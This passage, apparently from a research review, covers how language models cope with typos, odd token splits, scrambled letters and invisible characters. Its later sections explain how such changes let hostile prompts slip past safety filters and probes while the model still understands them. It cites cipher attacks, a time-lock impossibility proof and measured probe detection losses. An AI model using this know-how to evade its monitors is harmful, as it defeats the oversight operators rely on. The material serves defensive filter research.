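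To find the components responsible, Busigin and Pinter transplanted activations between words that share a piece. For example, the model recovers "poor" from "po" and "or", but fails to recover "error" from "err" and "or". The last piece is the same, so any difference at that position must come from the first piece. They copied the second layer's attention output at "or" from the successful run into the failed one. Across 6,409 such pairs, this closed 53% of the gap between the failed run and a full reconstruction of the word from the successful run. In the example, the activations for "error" moved towards "poor".

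The reverse test used pairs that share their first piece, such as "folder", which succeeds, and "food", which fails. Copying the attention output now closed only 1% of the gap, but copying the output of the feed-forward network in the same layer closed 53%. The model therefore rebuilds a word in two steps. Attention carries a signal about the earlier piece to the last one, and the feed-forward network then combines it with the last piece.

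Researchers disagree about the second step. Kaplan and colleagues describe it as looking up a stored word in the feed-forward network. When Busigin and Pinter gradually raised the network's output from zero to its normal strength, the match with the intact word rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95. They argue that a lookup would have produced a jump, so the network must be blending the pieces.

A model needs more layers to recover a word split into more pieces, because information reaches the last piece through the ones in between. With two pieces, the activations at the last piece contained most of what the model needed by the third layer, while with six pieces this took until the seventh. Across the twelve models in the study, those that represent the distance between two tokens generally needed one to five layers, and those that learn a separate code for each position in the text needed five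 to ten.

These depths seem to conflict with the results of Kaplan and colleagues, who could reliably decode split words only from about layer 8 of the same model. The two methods probably detect different stages. The early layers gather enough information for later layers to finish the word, but the activations don't resemble the word's row in the embedding table until some layers after that.

Activations in a model's early layers can also predict whether it will recover a word. Busigin and Pinter trained a probe on activations from the third layer. Given one successful and one failed split, the probe scored the successful one higher 94% of the time for isolated words and 97% for words within sentences. They left out the middle 60% of cases, so the probe only had to separate clear successes from clear failures. The study also used only words that exist as single tokens. Recovery may work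 differently for rare words and names, which the tokenizer always splits.

### Wrong and scrambled letters

After a typing error, a word's tokens no longer spell it, and the model may have to rely more on the surrounding text. In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) gave models dictionary definitions and asked for the word being defined. Both "a young swan" and "a youneg s5wan" should produce "cygnet". They also tested correctly spelled definitions cut into the same number of tokens as the misspelled ones, which separated the effect of the error from the effect of the split.

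They then looked for the neurons, single values inside the feed-forward networks, that responded most strongly to spelling errors. All the models had many in the middle layers, which combine information from the wider text. Gemma 2 also had many in its early layers, and Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 had many in their last ones. In the smallest Gemma, switching off the top 0.5% of neurons lowered accuracy on misspelled definitions from 86% to 73%, while switching off the same number of random neurons did no harm. But accuracy on correctly spelled definitions also fell, from 100% to 84%, so these neurons evidently help process language in general rather than only correcting spelling.

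Scrambled letters are a harder test. In *Word Form Matters*, Wang and colleagues (2025) kept the first and last letters of long words in place and shuffled some or all of the letters between them, turning "relationship" into "relatinioshp". They compared the models' activations for the scrambled and intact words on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. In Llama models with 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters, the match came close to 1 by the final layer when a quarter of the inner letters were scrambled, but reached only about 0.5 when all of them were. Blanking out the rest of the sentence changed the match very little.

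That last result is surprising, because people use context to read scrambled words. One likely explanation for it is that all the test words had at least ten letters, and a long word rarely shares its letters with another. Sperduti and Moreo (2025) studied words that do share their letters in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*. For example, "form" and "from" are the same word to a reader who ignores the order of the inner letters.

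Few English words can be turned into another word by rearranging only their middle letters. Among about 1.09 million different words in the British National Corpus, a large collection of English texts, 1,372 (0.12%) have this property. If the first and last letters can move too, so that "listen" matches "silent", the number rises to 13,904 (1.27%). Some of these words are very common, however. Based on their average frequency, the first group accounts for about 2.5 million of the corpus's roughly 100 million words and the second for about 36 million, so ambiguity is common in fully scrambled text.

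Context resolves most of the ambiguity. Sperduti and Moreo blanked out the ambiguous words and had BERT, an older Google model that fills gaps in sentences, choose between the candidates. It was right 96.58% of the time for words with the same first and last letters and 97.01% for the larger group. The test was favourable because the rest of each sentence was spelled correctly. BERT did much worse on pairs that occur in similar contexts. For example, when the right word was "spectre", BERT preferred it to "sceptre" only 39% of the time.

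The two researchers also trained three small versions of BERT from scratch on Wikipedia, one on normal text and two on text with rearranged letters. On a set of language tests, the model trained on normal text averaged 0.712. The model trained with each word's inner letters in alphabetical order averaged 0.675, and reached 0.709 after four times as much training. The model trained with all of each word's letters in alphabetical order stayed at 0.694 however long it trained. Most of the information therefore survives scrambling, especially if the first and last letters stay in place. But the last two models were trained only on rearranged text, so the result doesn't show how well an ordinary model would read it.

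### Invisible characters in exam questions

*On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (Zhuo, Ning and colleagues, 2025) describes a program meant to stop students from pasting exam questions into chatbots. The program inserts one, two or three invisible characters after every visible one. The question looks ordinary to a student, but copying it also copies the hidden characters. With one hidden character after each letter, "the" becomes six tokens.

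They expected this to make questions unreadable to a model, but found that it often didn't. The table shows accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics questions. "Thinking" means the model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

| Accuracy (%) | Clean | One per character | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4 | 88.5 | 80.0 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 96.4 | 79.8 | 52.2 | 36.6 |
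| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 95.6 | 57.5 | 7.0 | 2.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.6 | 10.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The hidden characters both split the words and add noise. To separate the two effects, the team also gave the models clean questions with one token per character. Llama-3.1-70B scored 88.3% on these, so splitting lowered its score by about 5 points and the added characters lowered it by nearly 80 more. Qwen3-30B without thinking fell from 94.1% to 91.4% with splitting alone, and to 43.4% with one invisible character after each visible one. In both models, the added characters caused most of the drop. This fits the account of word recovery above, in which the model has to combine information from a word's letters in the first few layers. Extra characters put the letters further apart and add tokens that attention has to process.

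A model has more trouble reading text when the inserted characters vary. In one comparison, Qwen3-30B scored 67.1% when all the inserted characters were the same and 2.2% when they were random picks from a set of 256. Visible characters such as asterisks did more harm than invisible ones. Inserted characters lowered scores less on Chinese versions of the questions than on English ones, probably because each Chinese character carries more information.

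Longer broken-up texts are also harder for models to read. Zhuo and colleagues put background passages of three lengths before the questions, and none of the passages helped to answer them. With thinking turned off, the longest passage lowered Qwen3-30B's accuracy only from 94.1% to 93.2% in clean text, but from 43.4% to 5.2% in text with one invisible character after each visible one.

Some models write out a clean copy of the question before they solve it. Qwen3-30B attempted this in about two thirds of its answers, but only a third of those copies were accurate. It solved the problem 93% of the time after an accurate copy, 28% after a faulty one, and 33% without a copy. These figures don't prove that copying helps, because easy questions may be easier both to copy and to solve. Better evidence comes from a test with an added instruction to remove the meaningless characters first. The model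 then made far more copies, and its accuracy rose from 43.4% to 66.0%.

Zhuo and colleagues conclude that when every second character of a text is junk, the model removes the noise implicitly, layer by layer, and then writes down the words it has recovered. It apparently doesn't copy the other characters one at a time, as a person might. It writes "the" as one token instead of spelling out t, h and e, even after the team showed it an example answer in single characters. This is weak evidence by itself, since a model could skip the junk internally and still write whole words. But a skipping rule should work as well at the end of a long text as at the beginning, and accuracy fell sharply with length. As the model read further into a question, its activations also drifted away from those for the clean version. Some parts of the attention mechanism do concentrate on the visible characters, but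 the team has not traced the whole process.

### Smaller models and other languages

Small models handle broken-up text much less well than large ones, even when it contains no noise. In Zhuo and colleagues' tests on mathematics questions, using one token per character lowers Qwen3's accuracy from 95.6% to 93.0% at 32 billion parameters, from 85.3% to 58.6% at 1.7 billion, and from 58.9% to 24.0% at 0.6 billion. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern on ARC-Easy, where Qwen2.5 loses 24.5 points at 1.5 billion parameters, 6.7 at 3 billion and 2.3 at 7 billion, and Gemma 2 loses 33.7 points at 2 billion and 3.5 at 9 billion. In both families, the larger models recover more words in their early layers.

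Size doesn't explain the differences between model families. Mistral-7B recovers words about as well as Qwen2.5-7B but loses 58.4 points, and Yang and colleagues could not find a feature of its design that explains this. Studies of activations need models with public parameters, so most of this evidence comes from models much smaller than the leading ones of 2026. If the trend with size continues, the leading models can read more heavily altered text than the models in these studies can.

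English is one of the easier languages for this task. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, repeated the splitting experiment in 27 languages. On average, random splits lowered Llama-3.1-8B's usual score by about 24%, Qwen3-8B's by 11% and Gemma-3-12B's by 10%. Splitting text into single characters lowered their scores by 41%, 16% and 21%. Scores fell more in languages whose words the tokenizer already cuts into many pieces.

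Longer input explains only part of the loss. When Ghosh and Jyothi tested only unusual splits with almost the same number of tokens as the canonical one, most of the loss remained. Qwen3-8B answered English questions almost as well as usual even when the splits were very fine, but its accuracy fell further in Basque, Dutch and Hungarian. Ghosh and Jyothi could not separate the effect of the tokenizer from the effect of how much training text there was in each language.

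## How far meaning, accuracy and replies survive

A model may recover most of the words in an altered question and still answer it differently. The claim that a change preserves meaning can refer to any of three things:

- a person would understand the altered text as they understood the original
- a model does a task as well with altered text, averaged over many questions
- a model gives the same reply to the altered text

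Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. Someone then doubles a few spaces in the questions, a change a person might not notice, and ten right answers become wrong while ten wrong answers become right. Accuracy is still 80%, but at least 20 replies have changed. Checking that replies stay the same is therefore a stricter test than checking that accuracy does, because identical replies would also give identical accuracy.

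A model can also fail on text that people understand easily. Altıntaş and colleagues changed "week" to "weak" in a question about the number of days in a week. Most people would notice the mistake and still answer seven, but six of the 14 TokSuite models got it wrong. Both spellings are single tokens, so splitting did not cause the errors.

Chatbots usually pick each token partly at random, so replies vary even when the prompt doesn't change. A fair test therefore has to measure how often the reply changes when the original prompt is repeated, and subtract that rate from the rate for altered prompts.

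### Wrong letters and missing words

In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) measured how quickly models' outputs change as a text gets noisier. They tested 18 language models from nine families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, and nine embedding models. An embedding model turns a sentence into a list of numbers, and sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. Search systems use these lists to find relevant documents.

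The team added four kinds of noise at a rate ε between 0 and 0.5:

- random characters, where each character has probability ε of being replaced
- keyboard errors, which put a neighbouring key's letter in place of the right one
- scanning errors, such as reading "rn" as "m"
- dropped words, where each word has probability ε of disappearing

The main test for embedding models was how well their similarity scores for pairs of sentences matched people's ratings. If ρ(ε) is the result at noise rate ε, the team fitted the curve

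ρ(ε) / ρ(0) = A·exp(−kε) + (1 − A)

*k* sets how fast performance falls, *A* is the share of performance that noise can destroy, and 1 − *A* is the share that remains at any noise level. *A* was about 1 for all nine embedding models. With *k* = 1.5 and 30% of the words missing, the formula gives exp(−0.45), or 64% of the usual performance. The measured values were 63% to 65%.

The nine models declined almost identically when words were missing, with *k* between 1.41 and 1.57. With random characters, *k* ranged from 5.68 to 8.70. At a noise rate of 10%, the models kept 87–89% of their usual performance with dropped words and 51–63% with random characters. However, the same noise rate affects more words when it applies to characters. Changing 10% of characters puts at least one error in about 41% of five-letter words (1 − 0.9⁵), while dropping 10% of words leaves the other 90% untouched.

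Tao and colleagues measured how much the models differed by dividing the standard deviation across models by the mean. For embedding models, this spread was 2.2% with dropped words, 10.2% with scanning errors, 11.4% with keyboard errors and 14.2% with random characters.

For language models, the team compared the probabilities that a model gives to each possible next token after the clean text and after the noisy text. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS), which is 0 if the probabilities are identical and about 0.69 if they don't overlap at all. For example, if a model gives "Paris" 90% and "Lyon" 10% after a clean question, but 60% and 40% after an altered one, JS is about 0.06, although "Paris" is still the most likely answer.

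Agreement, measured as 1 − JS, followed a curve of the same form. The spread across language models was 2.0% with dropped words and 4.8% with random characters, a smaller gap than for embedding models but in the same direction. On a subset of eight models, the spread was 5.5% with keyboard errors and 4.6% with scanning errors. One model's response to typing errors is therefore a less reliable guide to another's than its response to missing words. A small spread shows that the models decline by similar amounts, which may still be large.

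Larger models did not have steadier predictions. With 10% random characters, JS for the conversational versions of Qwen2.5 rose from 0.306 at 3 billion parameters to 0.362 at 72 billion. But larger models generally kept more of their accuracy in the splitting experiments described earlier. These results are compatible because accuracy depends only on whether the answer is right, while JS compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens. After a text full of errors, a good prediction may also have to allow for more errors.

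### Why a wrong letter disturbs more tokens

Tao and colleagues trace the difference to the tokenizer. Dropping a word removes its tokens and leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged, but changing a letter makes the tokenizer split the whole word again, as with "garden" earlier.

They measured the disturbance as the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one token sequence into the other. In the toy example, dropping "garden" takes one deletion, while changing its "a" takes one replacement and three insertions. Across five real tokenizers, random character changes disturbed the sequence 4 to 10 times as much as dropped words at the same noise rate. Part of this gap arises because a text has more characters than words, so the same rate produces more edits. The gap was smaller for single edits, where one changed character affected 2.7 to 3.7 tokens and one dropped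 word affected 1.0 to 1.7.

Several results support this account. Embedding models that share a tokenizer responded more alike, with a spread of 5.6% in one group and 8.6% in another, compared with 14.2% across all nine models. After the same training, CANINE, a model that reads single characters, kept 70% of its performance with 10% random characters, while three models that read longer tokens kept 49–55%.

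They also corrupted the same share of characters in unbroken runs instead of scattering them, which damaged fewer words. Going from single characters to runs of twelve reduced the disturbance from 0.73 to 0.36 edits per token and the spread across models from 14.3% to 5.6%.

Token disturbance is only part of the cause, though. When the team compared edits that disturbed the tokens equally, a word edit still moved the model's representation of the sentence about three times as far as a character edit. Deleting a word can remove information. For example, dropping "not" may reverse a sentence's meaning, while a reader can still recover the word from "nto".

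The tokenizer also doesn't explain why the embedding models agree so closely about missing words. Tao and colleagues attribute this agreement to contrastive training, which rewards a model for giving similar lists of numbers to sentences with related meanings. In eight models without this training, they found values of *k* for dropped words from 2.1 to 9.7. After all eight received the same contrastive training, the values ranged from 1.41 to 1.57. The spread with random characters also shrank, from 29.7% to 13.0%, but the models remained far apart.

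### Training on noisy text

Tao and colleagues then tested whether models handle character noise better if their training examples contain it. They trained two Qwen2.5 models to sort news stories into four topics and to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The table gives accuracy after ordinary training and then after training with noise.

| Accuracy (%), ordinary → noisy training | Clean text | 10% random characters | 30% random characters |
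|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, news | 67 → 68 | 67 → 69 | 46 → 59 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, reviews | 90 → 87 | 79 → 77 | 57 → 62 |
| 7 billion parameters, news | 76 → 72 | 76 → 73 | 61 → 66 |
| 7 billion parameters, reviews | 91 → 91 | 83 → 88 | 55 → 74 |

Training on noisy text helped in all four cases when the text was very noisy. The largest gain, 19 points, came where ordinary training had left the model's accuracy close to chance (50% for reviews). Performance on clean text fell by 3 or 4 points in two of the four cases, although the paper describes it as preserved. Those two cases were also slightly worse at 10% noise. This kind of training looks most useful for systems that regularly receive badly damaged text.

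It also made language models' predictions steadier. With 10% random characters, average JS fell from 0.30 to 0.17, and training on text with missing words gave the same result. But the spread between models with random characters rose from 4.9% to about 12%, so each model would still need its own test. For an embedding model, replacing half of the training pairs with a clean sentence and its noisy copy raised the share of its performance that it kept at 10% noise from 52% to 59%.

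### Typing errors and spacing in five languages

The models in Tao and colleagues' study differ in much more than their tokenizers. TokSuite removes most of the other differences. Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models of about a billion parameters with the same design, starting values and mix of text, but gave each a different existing tokenizer. They wrote 40 easy questions, such as what the capital of France is or how many legs a cow has, and translated them into Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish. Native speakers then made altered versions of the questions.

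The team measured the share of its usual accuracy that a model loses:

relative drop = (usual accuracy − accuracy on altered text) / usual accuracy

The table shows the average over the 14 models. A dash means that the team did not report that combination.

| Relative drop (%) | English | Italian | Turkish | Farsi | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors such as "doctro" | 15 | 23 | 17 | – | – |
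| Neighbouring keys | 18 | 18 | 24 | 26 | 19 |
| Spaces removed | 17 | – | – | – | 53 |
| Letters spaced out | 64 | – | – | – | – |
| Look-alike letters | 11 | – | – | – | – |
| Zero-width characters | – | – | – | 24 | −1 |

The loss reported for removing spaces in Chinese comes from the change of script, not from the missing spaces. Chinese normally has no spaces, so the team removed them from Pinyin, which writes Chinese in Latin letters, and the models had already lost 60% on Pinyin with its spaces intact. Zero-width characters did much more harm in Farsi, where they are a regular part of spelling, than in Chinese.

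Spacing out the letters of English questions cut the models' accuracy by 64%, from about 95% to about 34%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. A person can read the spaced-out questions slowly but without much trouble.

The choice of tokenizer made a clear difference, but no tokenizer was best in every language. With typing errors in English, the drop ranged from 8% with the TokenMonster and Llama 3.2 tokenizers to 24% with GPT-4o's. The model using the tokenizer of BLOOM, an older multilingual model, had the largest drop of any model in Turkish (25%) and the smallest in Italian (17%). These are small research models that use existing tokenizers, so the results are weak evidence about GPT-4o itself. In a set of 40 questions, each one is worth 2.5 points of accuracy, so small gaps in a single category are unreliable.

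TokenMonster had the smallest average drop across all kinds of alteration, 17%, although its vocabulary has only 32,000 entries and comes entirely from English text. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that its consistency helps. For example, it treats "hello" the same with or without a space before it, while many tokenizers have separate entries for the two. ByT5, which reads bytes, did better than most of the others, with an average drop of 22%.

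A small relative drop doesn't guarantee a good score. On unaltered English questions, the TokenMonster model answered 88% correctly and the Llama 3.2 model answered all of them correctly. Typing errors caused a relative drop of 8% in both scores, to about 81% and 92%. A user who makes typing errors would still be better off with the Llama 3.2 model.

TokSuite concludes that the tokenizer matters more than model size, but larger models did handle typing errors, spacing errors and similar noise better, and these are the alterations that matter most here. The paper compares models trained with the Llama 3.2 tokenizer at 0.3, 1 and 7 billion parameters. As size increased, the drop in accuracy from such noise fell from 20% to 15% to 9% in English, and from 26% to 24% to 14% in the other languages. The average drop over all alterations hardly changed (26%, 26% and 22%), but that average also includes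 mathematical notation, decorative lettering and other styles.

Much longer training probably helps as well. Published models from companies such as Alibaba, Google and Meta lost an average of 6% to noise in English and 16% in other languages. Qwen3-8B scored slightly higher on noisy English than on clean, presumably by chance. The published models also differ from the research models in size and training data, so the comparison can't show that longer training is the cause. Tests with easy questions also understate the problem, because a model may need only one recognisable word to find the answer.

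### Typing errors in patients' messages

In medicine, the direction in which a reply changes can matter more than average accuracy. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) tested whether medically irrelevant details affect a model's advice. The test material was 61 summaries of cancer patients with questions attached, and 147 health questions from Reddit. The four models tested were GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3, and Palmyra-Med, a model built for medicine.

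The team altered each message in nine ways, including changes to gender, tone and capitalization. To simulate typing errors, a program inserted or replaced letters at 3% of positions. To alter whitespace, it inserted one to three spaces or line breaks at 1.5% of positions. In a 600-character message, that means 18 wrong letters or nine unexpected gaps. The team chose these rates to be realistic but noticeable.

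Each model answered every version three times. Another model then extracted yes-or-no answers to three questions: whether the patient should manage the problem at home, whether they should visit a clinician, and whether they should receive a resource such as a laboratory test. The team measured how often each altered message changed these answers, then subtracted how often they changed when the original message was repeated. If answers changed in 17% of cases with the altered message and 10% with repetition alone, the excess would be 7 points.

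| Excess over repeating the original message (percentage points) | Typing errors | Extra whitespace |
|---|---|---|
| Advice about managing at home changed | 7.0 | 6.4 |
| Advice about visiting a clinician changed | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Advice about tests and other resources changed | 0.9 | 0.3 (not significant) |
| Changed to managing at home | 1.0 (not significant) | 3.6 |
| Changed to not visiting | 1.9 | 4.0 |
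| Changed to managing at home when clinicians disagreed | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| Changed to not visiting when clinicians disagreed | 1.1 (not significant) | 2.4 |

Typing errors made the advice less consistent without clearly pushing it towards less care at home. Extra whitespace did push it that way. It barely raised the total number of changes in advice about visits, but raised changes from "visit" to "don't visit" by 4 points, so changes in the opposite direction probably became rarer. Overall accuracy across these messages did not change, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the shift.

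After the whitespace change, the models made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male patients. According to MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*, Gourabathina began by studying gender and was surprised that extra whitespace changed the replies.

That article also reports a 7 to 9 percent increase in suggestions that patients manage at home, but the study's figure counts changes in both directions. Changes towards managing at home rose by an average of about 5 points across the nine alterations.

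The whitespace test may also have changed more than whitespace. The paper's example of a message with extra whitespace contains stray letters and the word "male" in the middle of other words, although the patient is a woman. This could be an error in preparing the table, but if the tested messages contained the same additions, whitespace alone did not cause the shifts.

Gourabathina and colleagues ran a separate test on 1,333 cases with a known diagnosis, and accuracy did fall. Typing errors reduced it by 6.5 to 7.5 points and whitespace by 6.7 to 9.1, depending on whether the model received a written case, a conversation or a summary. Swapping the patient's gender reduced accuracy by a similar 7.4 to 7.7 points even though it leaves almost every word intact, so disturbed tokens are unlikely to explain the whole drop.

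These experiments did not check whether clinicians would give the same advice after reading the altered messages. Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, compared models with 36 medical students and found that changes to gender and tone affected the models' decisions more than the students', but they did not test typing errors or whitespace. It seems very likely that a clinician could read a message with 3% wrong letters, but neither study measured this.

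### Spaces and separators in ordinary prompts

Extra spaces between words are a milder change than spaces inside words, and some tokenizers remove the extra ones. The tokenizers of mBERT and XGLM, another multilingual model, reduce any run of spaces, tabs or line breaks to one space, so doubling a space leaves the tokens exactly the same. GPT-2's tokenizer keeps every space as its own token, which preserves the layout of computer code but lets a doubled space affect the reply. Tran includes doubled spaces and padding around the prompt among the edits developers should test.

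A single space can also affect how a test scores a model. In multiple-choice tests, software often compares the probabilities the model gives to the tokens for A, B, C and D. Many tokenizers have separate tokens for a letter with and without a space before it. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compares scoring with each kind of token on MMLU, a large set of exam questions. Llama 3.1 8B scored 61.5% when the software used the letter alone and 63.9% when it used the letter with its space. With the space, the probabilities also matched the model's actual accuracy more closely, and calibration error fell from 2.58 to 0.50.

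The difference disappeared when numbers replaced the letters, because this tokenizer always separates a space from the digit after it. This supports the explanation that the token caused the change, not the look of the prompt. The effect was larger than that of rearranging the answer options, but far smaller than that of other layout changes, such as putting the options before the question, which lowered accuracy from 61.5% to 44.5%.

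Prompts often contain several worked examples before the real question, separated by a character. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) compares 30 choices for that character, including punctuation marks and a line break. Depending on the character, accuracy ranged from 77.6% to 82.6% for one combination of model and test, and from 35.0% to 74.9% for another. In the second case, a line break, probably the most natural choice, gave 59.8%.

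A careless change of layout, such as changing the character that separates examples, could easily outweigh the effect of the misspellings or look-alike letters being studied, even though a person would hardly care about it. The safest comparison keeps every space and separator the same in both versions and changes only the characters being tested.

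## Why a filter and a model judge the same text differently

A misspelling can change a filter's verdict on a message without changing how the model understands it. The argument that a hostile prompt can get through this way has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The filter decides from its own representation of the text, such as a row of code points or a list of activations.
2. The model answers from a different representation.
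3. Some changes push the filter's score across its threshold but leave the model's representation nearly intact.
4. So a hostile prompt can pass the filter while the task in it survives.

Let *s*(*x*) be the filter's score for a text *x*, and τ the threshold at which it flags a prompt. A change *T* gets a hostile text past the filter with its task intact if

*s*(*x*) ≥ τ, *s*(*T*(*x*)) < τ, and the model takes *T*(*x*) to mean what *x* means.

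The conclusion doesn't say that the model will help. It may still refuse, and another filter may catch its reply.

Security engineers know the problem from other software. MITRE's *Interpretation Conflict*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, covers any case where one product handles an input differently from another and acts wrongly as a result. An example would be a virus scanner that unpacks an attachment differently from the mail program that later opens it.

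Every filter computes its verdict from some representation of the text, but how much that representation differs from the main model's depends on the kind of filter. A pattern list works on characters, and a small classifier has its own tokenizer and parameters, so neither shares a representation with the main model. A judge built on the main model splits the user's text into the same tokens, but the judge's instructions change the activations. A probe differs least, because it reads the main model's own activations. However, it may read them from only one layer, or even one token, while the model can draw on all of them.

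The third premise needs evidence of how the filter and the model each respond to the same change in the text. Most of the experiments described so far tested only the model.

### Where the mismatch comes from

Filters that match text literally fail most abruptly, because one changed letter can turn a match into a miss. Adding misspellings to the filter's list helps little, since a six-letter word has 150 variants with one wrong letter (6 × 25) and 9,375 with two (15 × 25²), not counting look-alike characters, added spaces or invisible characters.

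A trained classifier has no such list, but its tokenizer may split a word differently from the main model's. In the TokSuite tests by Altıntaş and colleagues, the choice of tokenizer alone changed how much accuracy models lost to typing errors by up to a factor of three. A filter and a main model usually also differ in size, design and training, so their judgments may differ even more. According to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*, the company refined the tokenization of Prompt Guard 2, a classifier that developers can place in front of Llama models, to counter manipulated spaces and fragmented tokens.

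Filters also tend to have less capacity than the models they protect. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* has two versions, with 22 million and 86 million parameters. Llama-3.1-8B has more than 90 times as many as the larger version. Larger models generally recover broken-up words better, so a small filter is probably at a disadvantage, although its job is easier because it only has to classify a prompt as "benign" or "malicious", not answer it. Prompt Guard 2 can process 512 tokens at a time, and altered text uses more tokens per word, so less of it fits. Meta recommends splitting longer prompts into segments and scanning all of them.

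Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that a difference in computing effort can make filtering impossible in some cases. Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a way of locking a message so that anyone can lock it quickly but opening it takes a set number of steps, *t*. Each step needs the result of the one before, so adding computers doesn't help. The proof then runs as follows:

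1. A writer locks a harmful request in a puzzle and hides the puzzle in a prompt that looks harmless.
2. A model that can run for *t* steps opens the puzzle and follows the request.
3. A filter that runs for far fewer than *t* steps can't distinguish this prompt from a harmless one.

The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, a standard assumption in cryptography. It shows that some possible model has this weakness, not that every model does. Ball and colleagues concede that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way, but they answer that contrived weaknesses have led to real losses before, such as the 2016 theft of more than $60 million in the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The theorem rules out a fast filter that works for every possible model. It doesn't estimate how often a real filter fails on misspelled prompts, which take far less work to read than a time-lock puzzle takes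 to solve.

A filter with enough capacity can still fail if its training examples contained only clean text. Youstra and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, studied models that an attacker has retrained to understand a cipher, a rule for replacing letters or words with others. A probe trained only on plain text detected harmful requests in cipher poorly. Adding one family of ciphers to its training data, without changing the probe's design, greatly improved detection, even for cipher families it had not been trained on.

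Finally, a filter may have no decoding step, so that it has to judge an encoded string that looks nothing like the request. In the same tests, a lightweight moderation filter caught almost none of the harmful requests in cipher. *LLM Censorship* (2023) argues on theoretical grounds that a filter that checks replies can't verify that a text is acceptable if the user can reverse a transformation the filter doesn't know. The same reasoning should apply to a prompt when the model knows the transformation and the filter doesn't. This limit doesn't apply to published schemes such as Base64, because the filter's developer can look them up.

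Filters often miss a disguised request that the model can still interpret, which *Broken-Token* (2025) calls a critical flaw. Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) found this weakness in several prominent filters in *Bypassing LLM Guardrails*.

### Typing errors and a probe

The clearest measurements of both the filter and the model come from ordinary typing errors. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, first took 100 prompts of 100 to 300 words, replaced a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard, and compared the activations at the altered token in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. They measured the angle θ between the activations before the change (*x*) and after it (*x*′):

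cos θ = ⟨*x*, *x*′⟩ / (|*x*| |*x*′|)

A single typo rotated the activations by 43 to 56 degrees on average, depending on the model and layer, and hardly changed their length. If the activations have length *R* before and after the typo, a rotation by θ moves them a distance of 2*R* sin(θ/2), which is 73% to 94% of *R* for these angles. The activations of two different prompts differed by 35 degrees on average at the end of the message, but this is only a rough comparison because the position in the text is different.

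The team used only typos that left the number of tokens unchanged, so extra splitting didn't cause the rotation. A large change at the typo is unsurprising because the model received a different token there. But about ten tokens later, less than 15% of the change remained. When a typo came ten tokens before the end of a message, the activations at the end rotated by only 4.7 degrees in Llama.

For the second experiment, David and colleagues trained a linear probe to separate hostile messages from harmless ones. They used 168,440 messages from 29 public collections, about a third of them hostile. The probe read Llama's last-layer activations at a single position, the end of the user's message. They trained it on unaltered text and tested it on messages left out of training, first unaltered and then with everyday errors in letters, capitals and punctuation. The altered messages averaged 3.3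 edits each.

At a false positive rate of 1%, the probe's true positive rate fell from 97.4% on the original prompts to 85.4% on those with typing errors. Out of 10,000 hostile prompts, it would miss 260 in their original form and 1,460 with the errors. Both rates already allow for adjusting the threshold to keep false positives at 1%, so choosing a new threshold wouldn't recover the loss.

Most scores barely changed, but one hostile message in 20 lost at least 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1, and one harmless message in 20 gained 0.185 or more. Such changes can be hard to see in an overall measure. The chance that a random hostile message scored higher than a random harmless one fell only from 99.8% to 99.25%.

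The loss also depends on how many false alarms the developer accepts. At a false positive rate of 5%, the true positive rate fell by 2.8 points instead of 12. At the lower false positive rates that large services need, a similar probe might lose more than 12 points, though the study didn't test this.

### Whether the model still understood

To check the other half of the premise, David and colleagues gave the three models 100 prompts, half of them hostile, with and without typing errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the results. With the same mixture of errors as in the probe test, the models understood the altered prompt as the same request 96% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the kind of prompt. Their replies to the altered and original prompts were equivalent 82% to 96% of the time. The models always chose the most likely next token, so random variation doesn't explain the differences.

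These averages don't show how often the probe misses a prompt that the model still understands. Llama's rates for hostile prompts were 98% for understanding and 82% for equivalent replies. Suppose these rates applied to all 10,000 prompts in the example above. The probe would miss 1,460 prompts and the model would misunderstand 200. Even if the probe missed all 200 of the misunderstood prompts, another 1,260 would pass the filter and still make sense to the model.

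The same calculation is inconclusive for replies. The model would reply differently to 1,800 prompts, more than the probe would miss, so every missed prompt could be one whose reply changed. That seems unlikely, but the averages don't rule it out. The rates for hostile prompts also come from only 49 examples. The study gives good evidence that a prompt can pass this probe and remain understandable, but weaker evidence that the reply stays the same.

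### Three repairs

The probe read only one position, which was close to some of the errors. David and colleagues therefore tried designs that use more of the message, including some that Kramár and colleagues had developed or tested for Gemini. The table shows how many points the true positive rate fell, again at a 1% false positive rate.

| What the probe uses | A few errors near the end | Errors throughout the message |
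|---|---|---|
| The last position only | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| An average of the last 16 tokens | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| All tokens, averaged equally | 0.3 | 16.8 |
| All tokens, weighted by relevance | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| All tokens, keeping only the highest scores | 0.5 | 3.9 |

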